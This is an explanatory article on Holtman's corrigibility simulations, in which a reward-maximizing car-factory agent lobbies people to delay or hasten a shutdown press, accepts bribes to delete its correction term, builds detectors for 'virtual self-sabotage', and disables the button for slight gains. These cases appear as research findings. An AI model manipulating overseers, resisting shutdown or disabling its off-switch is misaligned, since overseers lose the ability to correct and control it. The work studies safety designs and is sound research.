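# Holtman's car-factory simulations and the lobbying objection to utility indifference

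## The car factory and the agent that lobbies

Some researchers want artificial agents to have a safety property called corrigibility. A corrigible agent does not resist when authorized people change its goals or switch it off. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman (2019) proposed a way to add this property to any agent that maximizes a numerical reward, and tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent can divert some of the factory's capacity into lobbying to delay people's decision to stop making petrol cars. Holtman revised the paper in April 2020 and released the simulator as open-source software.

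### Why a reward maximizer resists correction

A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. Suppose an agent always picks the action that leads to the largest total reward, and its programmers plan to replace its reward function with another. The agent evaluates this plan using its current function. After the replacement it would pursue something different, which would usually score lower on the current function than if it had carried on as before, so the agent can usually raise its score by preventing the replacement. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, add that this holds even if the agent can work out that its programmers meant to give it a different function all along, because the intended function plays no part in the calculation.

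This hardly matters for a limited machine. Engineers can fit a self-driving car with an emergency switch that the car cannot reach. Holtman sees the problem arising with agents that can build or take over new means of acting, including any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection. Such an agent doesn't need to touch the switch if it can influence the people who operate it.

Soares and colleagues think it is wrong to try to prevent this by subtracting reward for deception, manipulation, blocking the switch and so on. An agent that still stands to gain from influencing its programmers will look for ways to do so that fall outside the written definition of manipulation. They consider it a mistake to run a program that conducts such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. They want a design in which the incentive never arises, and they compare adding penalties to fixing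 a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

To make the problem precise they studied an agent with a shutdown button and wrote down five desiderata. Let R_N be the reward function that applies before the button press and R_S the one that applies after it. The agent's overall reward function, which combines the two, should then do the following:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down, as R_S defines shutting down, once someone presses the button.
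2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if those obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it leaves the agent maximizing R_N.

They knew of no design that met all five. The basic car-factory runs bear mainly on the second and third, since an agent violates the second if it lobbies for a later press and the third if it lobbies for an earlier one.

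### Utility indifference

Holtman develops an idea from Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator, or of the person, before it defected. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function only to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. He tied the detonation to a chance event such as a quantum measurement. For worlds in which the event happens, he subtracted the utility the AI could expect in that case and added the utility it could expect otherwise. Both outcomes then have equal expected value, so the AI gains nothing by trying to change the odds. Much of the appeal is that programmers can do this without understanding the rest of the utility function,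 which may be far too complicated for anyone to read.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives two reasons not to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. "The button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and giving a potential superintelligence a false belief could have unforeseeable consequences. He therefore changes the agent's values rather than its beliefs. The same paper extends the method from destroying an agent to correcting it. The agent moves from one utility function to another, and compensating terms ensure that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

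By 2017 there were several such methods. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sorted them by three goals: making an agent's reward depend on an event without motivating the agent to manipulate it, making the agent behave as if an event could never happen, and moving the agent seamlessly from one reward function to another. Their running example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people who wear them. If the robot maximizes the sum of its rewards for the two jobs, it gives everybody a wristband, because more wristbands mean more drinks to sell. The factory agent has much the same problem with its button, and Holtman's remedy belongs to the third group, seamless transitions.

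In the discussion under *New paper*, the forum post that announced his work, Holtman describes the button press as a "ritual" that people can perform to change the agent's utility function, and says the agent is indifferent to whether they perform it. He infers that such an agent has no motive to find out why people might be planning a press, because that knowledge would mainly help it stop or delay them.

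### The toy world

Holtman's simulated factory runs for 25 time steps. Its assembly line can make petrol cars or the same number of electric ones. At first, people prefer petrol cars, which are cheaper because they don't need an expensive battery pack. Then people discover unexpected disadvantages of petrol cars, deliberate at length, and press a button that tells the agent to stop making them. If nobody lobbies, they press the button at the end of step 6. Holtman suggests interpreting the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and the rewards as profit margins.

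A petrol car earns the agent 2 before the press and -2 after it. An electric car earns 1 throughout. At each step the agent chooses one of five actions:

| Symbol | Action | Reward before the press | Reward after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | -20 |
| `<` | Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press | 18 | -18 |
| `>` | Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press | 18 | -18 |
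| `e` | Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| `o` | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent thus makes one fewer petrol car in each step it spends lobbying. The effect of lobbying depends on the lobbying power, which is the number of time steps by which one lobbying action moves the button press. Holtman uses this number to represent the agent's intelligence, the loopholes left in any rules against lobbying that its designers wrote into R_N, and the ability of people and their institutions to resist. A low value could mean that the agent is bad at lobbying or that institutions resist it well, and the model does not separate the two.

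The agent maximizes value V, the sum of its future rewards, with each reward multiplied by 0.9 for every step until it arrives. A reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives in one step and as 8.1 if it arrives in two.

Holtman calls this agent "superintelligent", meaning only that it plans perfectly and has exact knowledge of its world. It predicts the future with a copy of the program that runs the world, so it has nothing to learn and makes no prediction errors. The world is small enough that all the simulations in the paper together run in under two seconds on a single processor core. Because the agent plans perfectly, none of its behavior in the results can be a mistake, so if it lobbies, it does so because lobbying increases its expected utility.

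### What the uncorrected agent does

Holtman first ran the agent without any balancing term, at sixteen levels of lobbying power. He prints each run as an action trace, a line of symbols with `#` marking the moment of the press. Five of the runs show the range:

| Lobbying power | Action trace | Petrol cars | Electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | 60 | 190 |
| 0.1 | `ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | 69 | 180 |
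| 0.5 | `>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeeeee` | 109 | 130 |
| 1.0 | `ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` | 231 | 0 |
| 2.0 | `ppppp>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p` | 240 | 0 |

Without lobbying power, the agent makes petrol cars for six steps, the people press the button, and the agent makes electric cars from then on.

At a lobbying power of 1.0, the agent lobbies in step 6 because doing so increases its discounted earnings. If it builds 10 petrol cars instead, it earns 20 in step 6, the press follows, and it earns 10 from electric cars in step 7. If it lobbies, it earns 18 in step 6, the press is delayed by one step, and it can still earn 20 from petrol cars in step 7. Lobbying therefore gives up 2 now to gain 10 one step later, which is worth 9 after discounting, for a net gain of 7. The agent faces the same choice with the same numbers in each step through step 24. It stops lobbying only in the last step, because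 a further delay would fall outside the factory's lifetime, so the press comes after production has ended. Over the whole run, lobbying raises the discounted total from about 139.7 to about 175.4.

Discounting also explains why the agent doesn't lobby in the first five steps. Lobbying in step 1 would move the button press just as far as lobbying in step 6, but the lost car would count for more, so the agent delays lobbying until it has to.

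At 0.5, the agent has to start lobbying right away. Each lobbying action takes a whole step but delays the press by only half a step, so the press eventually happens however much the agent lobbies. The agent starts in step 1, lobbies eleven times in a row, and moves the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 12.

In the run at 0.1, a single action worth a tenth of a step delays the press by a full step. The simulation moves in whole steps, and the traces fit a rule by which a press due slightly after the end of step 6 takes place at the end of step 7. Holtman concludes that the agent will use any ability to lobby, but at the lowest settings that conclusion depends partly on this rounding. If a tenth of a step had added only a tenth of a step's extra profit, 0.9 after discounting, that profit would not have covered the cost of 2.

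When lobbying power is 2.0, the button is never pressed. Each lobbying action delays the press by two steps, so the agent can alternate between lobbying and full production and still put off the press until the factory closes. The button also goes unpressed in every other run with power of 1.5 or more. A more powerful agent needs to lobby less. At 5.0 it lobbies only four times in 25 steps and gives up four cars, compared with nineteen cars at 1.0. An attempt to detect the problem by measuring lobbying effort could therefore miss the strongest lobbyist, which is among the least active.

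In all of these runs, the agent switches to electric cars as soon as the button is pressed, as the first desideratum requires. It fails the second by lobbying, even though its reward function doesn't mention lobbying, which is why Holtman calls the incentive "emergent". He made this incentive possible by choosing prices that make a late press profitable and by giving the agent a lobbying action. These first runs are meant only to show that the toy world is rich enough to contain the problem, and they do.

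### Tuning the reward by hand

The agent lobbies because a step of making petrol cars before the press earns 20, while a step of making electric cars after it earns only 10. An obvious fix is to make these rewards equal. Holtman held lobbying power at 0.6 and varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5. At 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press, though less at 1.5 than at 1.0. At 2, it doesn't lobby, and the press comes after step 6. At 2.5 and above, it lobbies for an earlier press, because making electric cars under R_S now earns more than making petrol cars before the press.

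The reward can be slightly off the balance point without making lobbying worthwhile, because the agent has to give something up to lobby. With a reward of 1.8, one step of delay would gain 2 a step later, which is worth 1.8 now and does not make up for the lost petrol car. Only a reward of 2 leaves nothing to gain from lobbying, however little the agent gives up to do it. Soares and colleagues observe the same in their own model, where a payoff near the balance point may be enough when the agent must give up a lot to manipulate, but has to be closer when it gives up less.

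They had also proved the two-sided failure in more general terms. In their model the agent acts once, the people press the button or refrain, and the agent acts again, collecting a fixed payoff *c* if it shuts down after a press. Suppose some manipulative action costs the agent χ and raises the probability of no press by δ. The agent prefers to manipulate whenever

δ (v − c) > p χ

where *v* is the value of carrying on unpressed after manipulating, and *p* is the probability of no press if the agent leaves the people alone. However small δ is and however large the cost, a low enough *c* satisfies the inequality. By the mirror-image argument, a high enough *c* makes it worthwhile to cause the press. Soares and colleagues find that second case potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach the button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it.

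So a correct number exists, and in the factory it is easy to find. Holtman still rejects the method because the designers must build the exact balance into the reward function before they start the agent. They can do this in the toy world, where they know both prices and the line's output for all 25 steps. Outside the toy world, the balance shifts as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now has more to gain by continuing, so it has a reason to prevent the button press.

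The people could instead wait until they press the button to set the reward, when they would know the facts. But then the agent could lobby them about the amount too, and it would gain from every increase it talked them into. Holtman takes from Armstrong a way around both difficulties. The agent itself computes the balancing amount when the people press the button, so neither they nor the designers have to supply it.

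## The balancing term that removes the incentive to lobby

Holtman found the term by experiment. He left an open slot, f, in the agent's reward function, put different corrections into it, and ran the factory to see whether the agent still lobbied. The reward for each step depends on the button:

| Button at the start of the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| Nobody has pressed it | R_N |
| People have just pressed it | R_S + f |
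| People pressed it earlier | R_S |

The correction enters the total only once, in the first step after the press. With f set to zero, this is the uncorrected agent. The correction that stopped the lobbying is

f_c = V(R_N, for an agent pursuing R_N) − V(R_S, for an agent pursuing R_S)

The agent computes both values from the same starting point, the state in which people have just pressed the button. V(R_N) is the reward that R_N would give over the rest of the factory's life if an agent pursuing R_N ran the factory. R_N doesn't depend on the button and gives 2 for each petrol car, so that agent would keep making petrol cars. V(R_S) is the reward that R_S would give over the same period if an agent pursuing R_S ran the factory, and that agent would make electric cars.

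### A press after step 6

If people press the button at the end of step 6, 19 steps remain. A reward of 1 in each of them is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁸, or about 8.65. Continuing with petrol cars at 20 a step is worth about 173, and switching to electric cars at 10 a step is worth about 86.5. The balancing term is the difference, also about 86.5. The agent receives it in step 7 on top of its ordinary reward for electric cars, which brings its total from step 7 onward to about 173, the same as it would have had from petrol cars.

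The correction needs both values. If it only added V(R_N), the agent could expect 86.5 + 173 = 259.5 after the press and would lobby for an earlier press. If it only subtracted V(R_S), the agent could expect 0 after the press and would have more reason to delay it than the uncorrected agent has.

The amount depends on when the press comes:

| Press at the end of step | Steps left | Continuing with petrol | Switching to electric | Balancing term |
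|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 180.3 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| 6 | 19 | 173.0 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| 12 | 13 | 149.2 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| 24 | 1 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

An earlier press brings a larger payment but ends the petrol income sooner. These two effects cancel, so the agent gains nothing by hurrying people along. Its discounted total, seen from step 1, is about 185.6 whenever the press comes, the same as for 25 steps of petrol cars.

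With a lobbying power of 1.0, the uncorrected agent gained 7 by lobbying in step 6. If the corrected agent builds ten petrol cars in that step, it earns 20, and the steps from 7 onward are worth 173. If it lobbies for a later press instead, it earns 18 in step 6. It then earns 20 from petrol cars in step 7, the press follows, and the balancing term makes up the difference for the remaining 18 steps, so the steps from 7 onward are still worth 173. The agent therefore loses 2 overall by lobbying for a later press, and it would lose 2 in the same way by lobbying for an earlier one.

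Tuning the reward by hand produced the same balance. When an electric car was worth 2 after the press, the remaining 19 steps also totaled 173. The balancing term instead leaves the electric car's value at 1 and pays the difference at once. If an agent won the lottery before the press, V(R_N) would rise, and so would the payment. The payment exists only in the agent's calculation, and the factory's profits are the same as in an ordinary run without lobbying.

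The balancing term also does not change how the agent behaves after the press. The state at the press fixes the term's value, so nothing the agent does from step 7 onward can alter it, and the agent can add to its total only by doing what R_S rewards.

Holtman compared the two agents at lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0. The uncorrected agent lobbies at all five. The corrected agent produces the same trace each time:

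`pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee`

The agent's lobbying power makes no difference because the agent gains nothing by moving the press, no matter how far one lobbying action would move it.

The corrected agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when someone will press the button, and in some corner cases this prediction affects what the agent does. Holtman therefore warns that it is convenient but not quite accurate to say the agent believes nobody will ever press the button.

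Armstrong and O'Rourke had already described a balancing term of the same form for an agent that switches reward functions at a set time. They proved that their agent acts optimally for the old function until the change and for the new one afterwards. They also warned that the term is not stable, because an agent that deleted it from its code would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggested subtracting very slightly less than the full value of the new function, which leaves the agent a small surplus to protect. In the factory, a surplus of one percent would be worth less than 1 when the button is pressed, too little to justify a lobbying action that reduces utility by 2.

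### The 2015 formula and the arm that presses the button

Soares and colleagues had tried a similar correction in their own model. With *a*₁ for the agent's first action, taken before the people decide about the button, their correction is

f(*a*₁) = E[R_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[R_S | press; *a*₁]

E stands for the expected total reward, and the vertical bar means "given that". If the people press the button, the agent receives a bonus equal to what it could expect given no press, and a penalty equal to what it could expect given a press. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down after a press and that, before the press, it always chooses the action with the highest expected R_N given that no press occurs. It therefore won't give up any of that expected reward to make a press more or less likely.

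An agent can raise this conditional expectation without improving anything. In their example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected reward is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected reward given no press would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't change the odds of the coin toss.

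Soares and colleagues call this an incentive to "manage the news", and it exists however unlikely the good outcome is. An agent could take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed unless it got the best outcome. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever a gamble failed, so that people would press the button for it. The agent would also have a reason to change its programmers if it expected them to shut it down after what it regarded as very good news. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem where conditional reasoning had failed, but left the idea for later work.

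The balancing term uses the value that an agent pursuing R_N would obtain starting from the world as it is just after the press, including the button. This value is not conditional on no press occurring.

### Two faults in the simulator

Holtman put the 2015 formula into his simulator, mainly to check that the simulator reproduced failures others had predicted. He first had to decide what *a*₁ means in a factory that runs for 25 steps. He took it to be the single action just before the press, not everything the agent had done up to then. The correction therefore goes back one step, replays that action, and estimates the future from there.

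This version breaks down because the factory agent predicts perfectly and knows one step ahead that the press is coming. The expected reward given no press is then an average over outcomes with zero probability, so computing it means dividing by zero. To get a result, Holtman had the simulator use zero wherever this happened, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The agent lobbies for a later press at all five lobbying powers. With the bonus at zero and the penalty still in place, it can expect less after the press than an agent with no correction. No other fixed number would have worked, since the right amount changes with the time of the press.

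Holtman then removed both conditions from the formula but kept the step back. This variant does better, though it now lobbies in the other direction when its lobbying power is high:

| Lobbying power | Actions up to the press |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | `pppppp#` |
| 0.5 | `pppppp#` |
| 1.0 | `p<<p#` |
| 2.0 | `<<#` |
| 5.0 | `<#` |

The cause is an accidental bonus. Suppose the agent's last action before the press was to build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press. The correction replays this action under both reward functions. The nine cars are worth 2 each under R_N, or 18 in total, and −2 each under R_S, or −18 in total. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the agent a bonus of 36 that it should not have.

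The agent gets a bonus of this kind whether or not it lobbies, but lobbying can bring the bonus sooner, and discounting makes an earlier bonus worth more. If the agent doesn't lobby, its last action before the press is to build ten petrol cars, and the same subtraction gives a bonus of 40. That bonus comes after six steps, so it is worth about 21 at the start of the run. At a lobbying power of 5.0, one lobbying action in step 1 brings the press forward to the end of that step, and the bonus is then 36, worth about 32 at the start. The agent gains about 11 and loses one car worth 2. At a power of 0.5, it would have to lobby twice to move the press by one step, and the gain would be smaller than the loss.

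The result reflects Holtman's translation more than the original formula. Soares and colleagues evaluate the agent's whole history at once, so the value that R_S gives to the first action appears in both the agent's reward and the penalty, and cancels. In the factory, the agent has already collected its reward for that step under R_N when the correction evaluates the step again under R_S. Soares and colleagues also noted that a longer model would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, a complication they left out. The problem with the arm, by contrast, is present in their own model.

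### The gamble in the factory

Holtman built the arm into the factory too. He switched lobbying off and gave the agent one new action, available only in step 3, that builds an arm and then gambles a step's production. If the agent wins, it makes 20 petrol cars in that step, twice the usual number. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. The arm itself costs nothing. He ran three agents at five probabilities of winning:

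| Probability of winning | Uncorrected agent | Agent with the 2015 formula | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Doesn't gamble |
| 0.4 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Doesn't gamble |
| 0.5 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The uncorrected agent is the most cautious because an early press would lower its utility. If it loses, it gives up the step's production and three further steps of petrol cars, which after discounting are worth about 24 more than electric ones. It needs about a 0.69 probability of winning to break even.

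The agent with the 2015 formula gambles even when its chance of winning is only 0.3. It assumes the arm won't press the button, which is only possible if the agent wins, so it treats the doubled output as certain whatever the odds. Soares and colleagues had predicted this behavior.

The corrected agent considers only the cars at stake in step 3. It can have 20 cars for certain or a chance of 40, so it breaks even when that chance is 0.5. An early press doesn't matter to it because the balancing term would make up for the lost petrol income. It has no incentive to seek or avoid the arm, so it takes the arm whenever it comes with a gamble worth taking for other reasons. Holtman counts its behavior at 0.5 and above as a failure of the third desideratum, which forbids giving the agent an incentive to cause the press.

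Holtman's remedy is to make the arm take significant resources to build. In the simulation, building it takes none, and the agent cannot gamble without it. He describes a richer world in which designers have added this requirement and the agent can take the same gamble with or without an arm. The agent would then gamble without one, because building it would use up resources and bring in no reward. Similarly, the corrected agent does not lobby because it would lose a car by doing so.

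### When avoiding the button pays

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a case in which interfering with the button brings a small gain. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent is uncertain what people value and learns it from their behavior. Carey asked whether people can still stop such an agent when its programmers have made a mistake. In his small decision games, the agent has a faulty reward function in 10 percent of cases. In half of those, or 5 percent of all cases, the fault leads the agent toward an outcome worth −50 to people unless they can shut it down. That possibility alone lowers the expected result by 2.5, while people can gain at most 2, so without a working shutdown they lose on average whatever instructions they give.

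Carey assumed that the agent always obeys a shutdown instruction once it reaches a state where people can give one, but that it can also take a route around that state. He then added a simple form of utility indifference, which gives an agent that shuts down as much reward as it would have expected, on reaching that state, from carrying on. If the detour slightly reduces the agent's reward, the agent doesn't take it. People can then shut down the faulty agent, and with the right instructions they gain 0.9 on average. If the detour slightly increases the agent's reward, the agent takes it, and no instructions give people a positive expected result. Carey thinks a small increase is as realistic as a small reduction, since an agent might find another use for the shutdown button's hardware, so he calls the method brittle.

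The balancing term has the same weakness. It also compares continuing with switching only from the moment of the press, so it doesn't cancel what the agent earns before then. If a lobbying step produced eleven petrol cars instead of nine, the corrected agent would lobby at every opportunity for the extra car, while remaining indifferent to when the press came.

Carey also considered setting the compensatory reward equal to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, including the effect of the detour. The agent would then be exactly indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. A rule that it must defer to people whenever it is indifferent would settle the choice. But the agent would be indifferent whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, so it would have to ask for instructions constantly, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy. He left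 the problem unsolved. Holtman's remedy breaks ties in favor of the action that uses fewer resources, so the agent doesn't have to ask anyone, but it depends on designers finding every way to interfere with the button and making sure that none of them benefits the agent.

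## What the proof assumes, and simulations in which the assumptions fail

The factory is a single small world, but Holtman also proves a general result that covers worlds with chance events and agents that build new machines or alter their own code. Until the button is pressed, the corrected agent acts exactly as an agent pursuing R_N would, and afterwards it acts exactly as an agent pursuing R_S would. If the designers add a penalty to R_N, the R_N agent in the comparison has that penalty too.

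### How the proof works

After the press, the balancing term is already fixed, so the agent's choice depends only on R_S.

For the time before the press, the proof depends on what the agent can expect at the moment of the press:

V(R_S) + [V(R_N) − V(R_S)] = V(R_N)

The V(R_S) outside the brackets is what the agent will earn by following R_S from then on, and the bracketed part is the balancing term. The two V(R_S) terms cancel, leaving V(R_N). An agent looking ahead from an earlier step therefore adds up R_N rewards up to the button press and then adds V(R_N). An agent pursuing R_N would get the same total for the same action, so both agents rank their options identically. They could still break ties differently, so Holtman gives them the same tie-breaking rule, which favors actions that leave the reward function unchanged.

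The result holds under three conditions:

- **C1:** The agent keeps its reward function. Neither its own actions nor anything else in the world changes the function. This also applies to the imagined agents whose futures the balancing term compares.
- **C2:** Rewards do not depend on which function the agent holds. Ten petrol cars score 20 under R_N whatever function is stored in the agent that built them.
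- **C3:** Physics does not depend on it either. The same action has the same consequences whichever function the agent holds.

The cancellation needs these conditions because the two R_S values belong to different agents. The real agent has a combined function containing R_N, R_S and the balancing term, which it keeps after the press. The value inside the brackets belongs to an imagined agent that has only R_S. The two values are equal only if replacing one function with the other changes nothing else.

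The proof establishes the first and fifth desiderata, which require the agent to obey the button and otherwise maximize R_N. It doesn't directly establish the second and third, which forbid incentives to prevent or cause a press. It shows only that the corrected agent treats the button as an R_N agent would, and some R_N agents have reasons to interfere with the button.

Holtman simulates failures of C1 and C3. C2 is a condition on the reward functions themselves, and every function in the paper satisfies it.

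### A bribe to drop the balancing term

In the model, the reward function is part of the world, so the agent can rewrite it, but it usually has a reason not to. Holtman tested this in runs of 15 steps instead of 25, letting the agent change one reward in step 3 without losing any cars. The agent is indifferent to whether R_N gives 1 or 1.5 for an electric car, because it would build petrol cars either way. It refuses to raise that reward to 2 or more.

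It also won't change R_S so that a petrol car earns 1 or more after the press. The reason is less obvious, since the agent plans as if no press will come. But it calculates the balancing term with the original R_S, assuming that electric cars will earn 10 a step. If it made petrol cars instead, it would lose 20 a step under the original R_S, and the term wouldn't compensate for the loss.

Soares and colleagues used a model in which nothing could alter the reward function. They found that the agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behavior, and Holtman partly blamed their choice of model for this result. In later comments on the Alignment Forum, he no longer fully supported this explanation. He now thinks their design failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual, a calculation of what would follow if one fact were different.

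The incentive to keep the function has a price. In another simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat appears just before step 3 and offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the balancing term. At a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refuses 4 cars and accepts 6. After accepting, it is an uncorrected agent and lobbies for a later press:

`ppA>>>>>>>p#eeee`

The `A` marks the step in which the agent accepts the offer. The agent then lobbies seven times, giving up one car each time. By the original function, those seven cars are worth about 9.4 at the time of the offer. Four extra cars bring in only 8, while six bring in 12, so the smallest offer the agent would accept is just under five cars.

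Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned that an agent could delete a balancing term without losing anything. In the factory, the agent would lose by deleting it, because it would then waste cars on lobbying. If the agent had no way to lobby, it would lose nothing, as they said, and only the tie-breaking rule would keep it from deleting the term.

The agent foresees the offer, and at some lobbying powers it begins to lobby before the Cat arrives. With a bribe of six cars, the runs include these:

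| Lobbying power | Action trace |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | `ppApp>>>>>>>>>p#` |
| 1.5 | `<<A#eeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 2.0 | `<<#eeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 8.0 | `ppApp>ppppppp>p` |

At 1.5, the agent gives up two cars to bring the press forward to the end of step 3. It can then accept the bribe without wasting more cars later, since an uncorrected agent has nothing left to lobby for after the press. At 2.0, the press comes before the Cat does, and the agent never accepts the bribe, probably because the balancing term gives it what an R_N agent would have earned, and an R_N agent would have taken the extra cars.

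Holtman finds it very encouraging that an agent expecting to lose its utility function prepares its successor to do as well as possible under the original one. In these two runs, though, the preparation consists of lobbying, which the balancing term was supposed to prevent. He leaves open whether a clever attacker could use such preparations to cause harm.

He fixes this by applying a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's reward function changes from one step to the next. The agent then refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Since each car is worth 2, the penalty raises the number of cars the agent requires from about five to about 5,005.

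A larger penalty would be a stronger deterrent, but it has drawbacks. In a richer world, the agent might devote a lot of its resources to protecting its function against remote dangers such as giant meteorites. The agent would also be easy to blackmail. Suppose someone threatens to alter its function unless it hands over two cars, which together are worth 4 units of utility. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent does better by giving in if the threat has more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being real.

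No penalty helps in a world with what Holtman calls the Unstoppable Weasel, an animal that gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring. The agent can do nothing to keep its function, so no design is corrigible there. Holtman concludes that any proof of corrigibility must restrict what the world may contain, and that some version of C1 seems unavoidable. When forum users later asked whether his work had solved corrigibility, he referred them to the Weasel and said the answer depended on what they meant by "solved".

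### A detector that brings lobbying back

Holtman found the next failure while writing the proof. He couldn't complete it without assuming C3, so he asked whether an agent could gain by deliberately making C3 false, and found that it can.

In this simulation, the agent can interrupt production in step 3 to build a device with a sensor that reads the agent's reward function. If the sensor detects R_S, the device slows or stops the production of electric cars. The device never activates in the real factory, because the agent holds the combined function throughout, but it does activate in the imagined future where the agent holds R_S alone. The balancing term subtracts the value of that future.

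Suppose people press the button with 19 steps left, and the device would halve electric-car production:

| | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings under R_S | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Plus V(R_N) | 173.0 | 173.0 |
| Minus V(R_S) for the imagined agent | 86.5 | 43.2 |
| Total at the press | 173.0 | 216.2 |

The agent gains about 43 by sabotaging a factory that exists only in its own calculation. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage". The gain is larger when more steps remain, and the agent discounts it less if it comes sooner, so it lobbies for an earlier press. In the runs, `S` marks the step in which it builds the device:

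| Lobbying power | Actions up to the press |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | `ppS<<#` |
| 0.7 | `<<S<#` |
| 0.8 | `<<S<#` |
| 1.0 | `p<S<#` |
| 1.5 | `<<S#` |

One repair is to hide the reward function. After the press, the real agent and the imagined one behave identically, so a device can distinguish them only by examining the computer. Holtman proposes shielding the computer, surrounding it with noise generators, and penalizing the agent if anything enters a safety zone around them. Building a working detector would then lose the agent more than it could gain. But an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might believe that an impossible detector would work, and that belief would be enough to give it an incentive to build one, because the payoff arises in the agent's calculation.

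Holtman's preferred repair changes the balancing term to f_cT, in which both imagined agents physically hold the same combined function as the real agent. They differ only in how the calculation treats that function, which is as R_N for one and as R_S for the other. A sensor would find the same function in all three agents, so the real agent could not build a device that singles out the R_S case.

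This removes the need for C2 and C3, because the proof no longer replaces one stored function with another. The proof still requires a version of C1, under which the real agent and both imagined agents must keep the combined function. A Cat with a large enough bribe could still break that condition. Holtman says the revised agent's behavior in such cases is not well understood. The paper supports f_cT with a proof but no simulation.

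### Incentives already in R_N

Even when all three conditions hold, the agent may interfere with the button if R_N rewards it for doing so. Holtman added two actions in step 3, one that presses the button and one that disables it permanently. Either action also changes the number of cars that the factory makes in that step:

| Output in step 3 if the agent interferes | What the corrected agent does |
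|---|---|
| 98% or 99% of normal | Leaves the button alone |
| 100% | Is indifferent between leaving, pressing and disabling it |
| 101% or 102% | Presses or disables it, with no preference between them |

One percent of a step's output is a tenth of a car, worth 0.2. The agent may disable the button for that gain and then make petrol cars until the factory closes. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that the agent is equivalent to an R_N agent, because an R_N agent would also take the extra output. The corrected agent took the gamble with the button-pressing arm for the same reason.

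As with the arm, Holtman's remedy is to make interference use up resources. He considers an attack that leads the agent to disable the button silently more dangerous than one that leads it to press the button, so he would make disabling it use as many resources as possible. In his example, people run a remote center that regularly sends the agent messages, signed with a secret key, permitting it to keep using R_N. The agent treats missing messages as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. If the connection fails by accident, the factory stops making petrol cars, which is the safer way to fail.

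He expects such measures to be fairly easy to build, but acknowledges that a smart attacker might still create a situation in which interference is worthwhile. Designers could also write a rule into R_N against approaching the button's hardware, but the agent might find loopholes.

### What the agent neglects

The corrected agent plans like an R_N agent, so it doesn't prepare for the button press. In one test, it can give up a step of production to double the petrol line's output. It does this even in step 6, right before people press the button, and never builds a car on the improved line. It does so because the balancing term gives it the utility of the cars that an R_N agent would have gone on to make.

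The agent also passes up investments that would pay off after the press. In step 3, it can interrupt production to improve the electric-car line, which normally makes 10 cars a step. If the improved line would make 20, the agent declines, even though the interruption would reduce reward by only 20 and the extra cars in the nine steps after the press would add about 40. Under R_N, 20 electric cars are worth no more than 10 petrol cars, so the improvement has no benefit to the agent. It invests only when the improved line would make 25, and then switches to electric cars before the press. Holtman accepts this inefficiency in exchange for corrigibility.

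Neglect becomes a safety problem when the agent loses the equipment it needs to obey R_S. In another simulation, something will disable the electric-car line in step 10 unless the agent gives up one car in step 3 to prevent it. The uncorrected agent does this, but the corrected agent does not. As a result, the corrected agent makes electric cars for three steps after the button press and then stands idle.

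Holtman therefore adds a sixth desideratum: the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for minimally successful shutdown behavior. To meet it, he adds a penalty, g_c, to R_N:

g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S) < 5, and 0 otherwise

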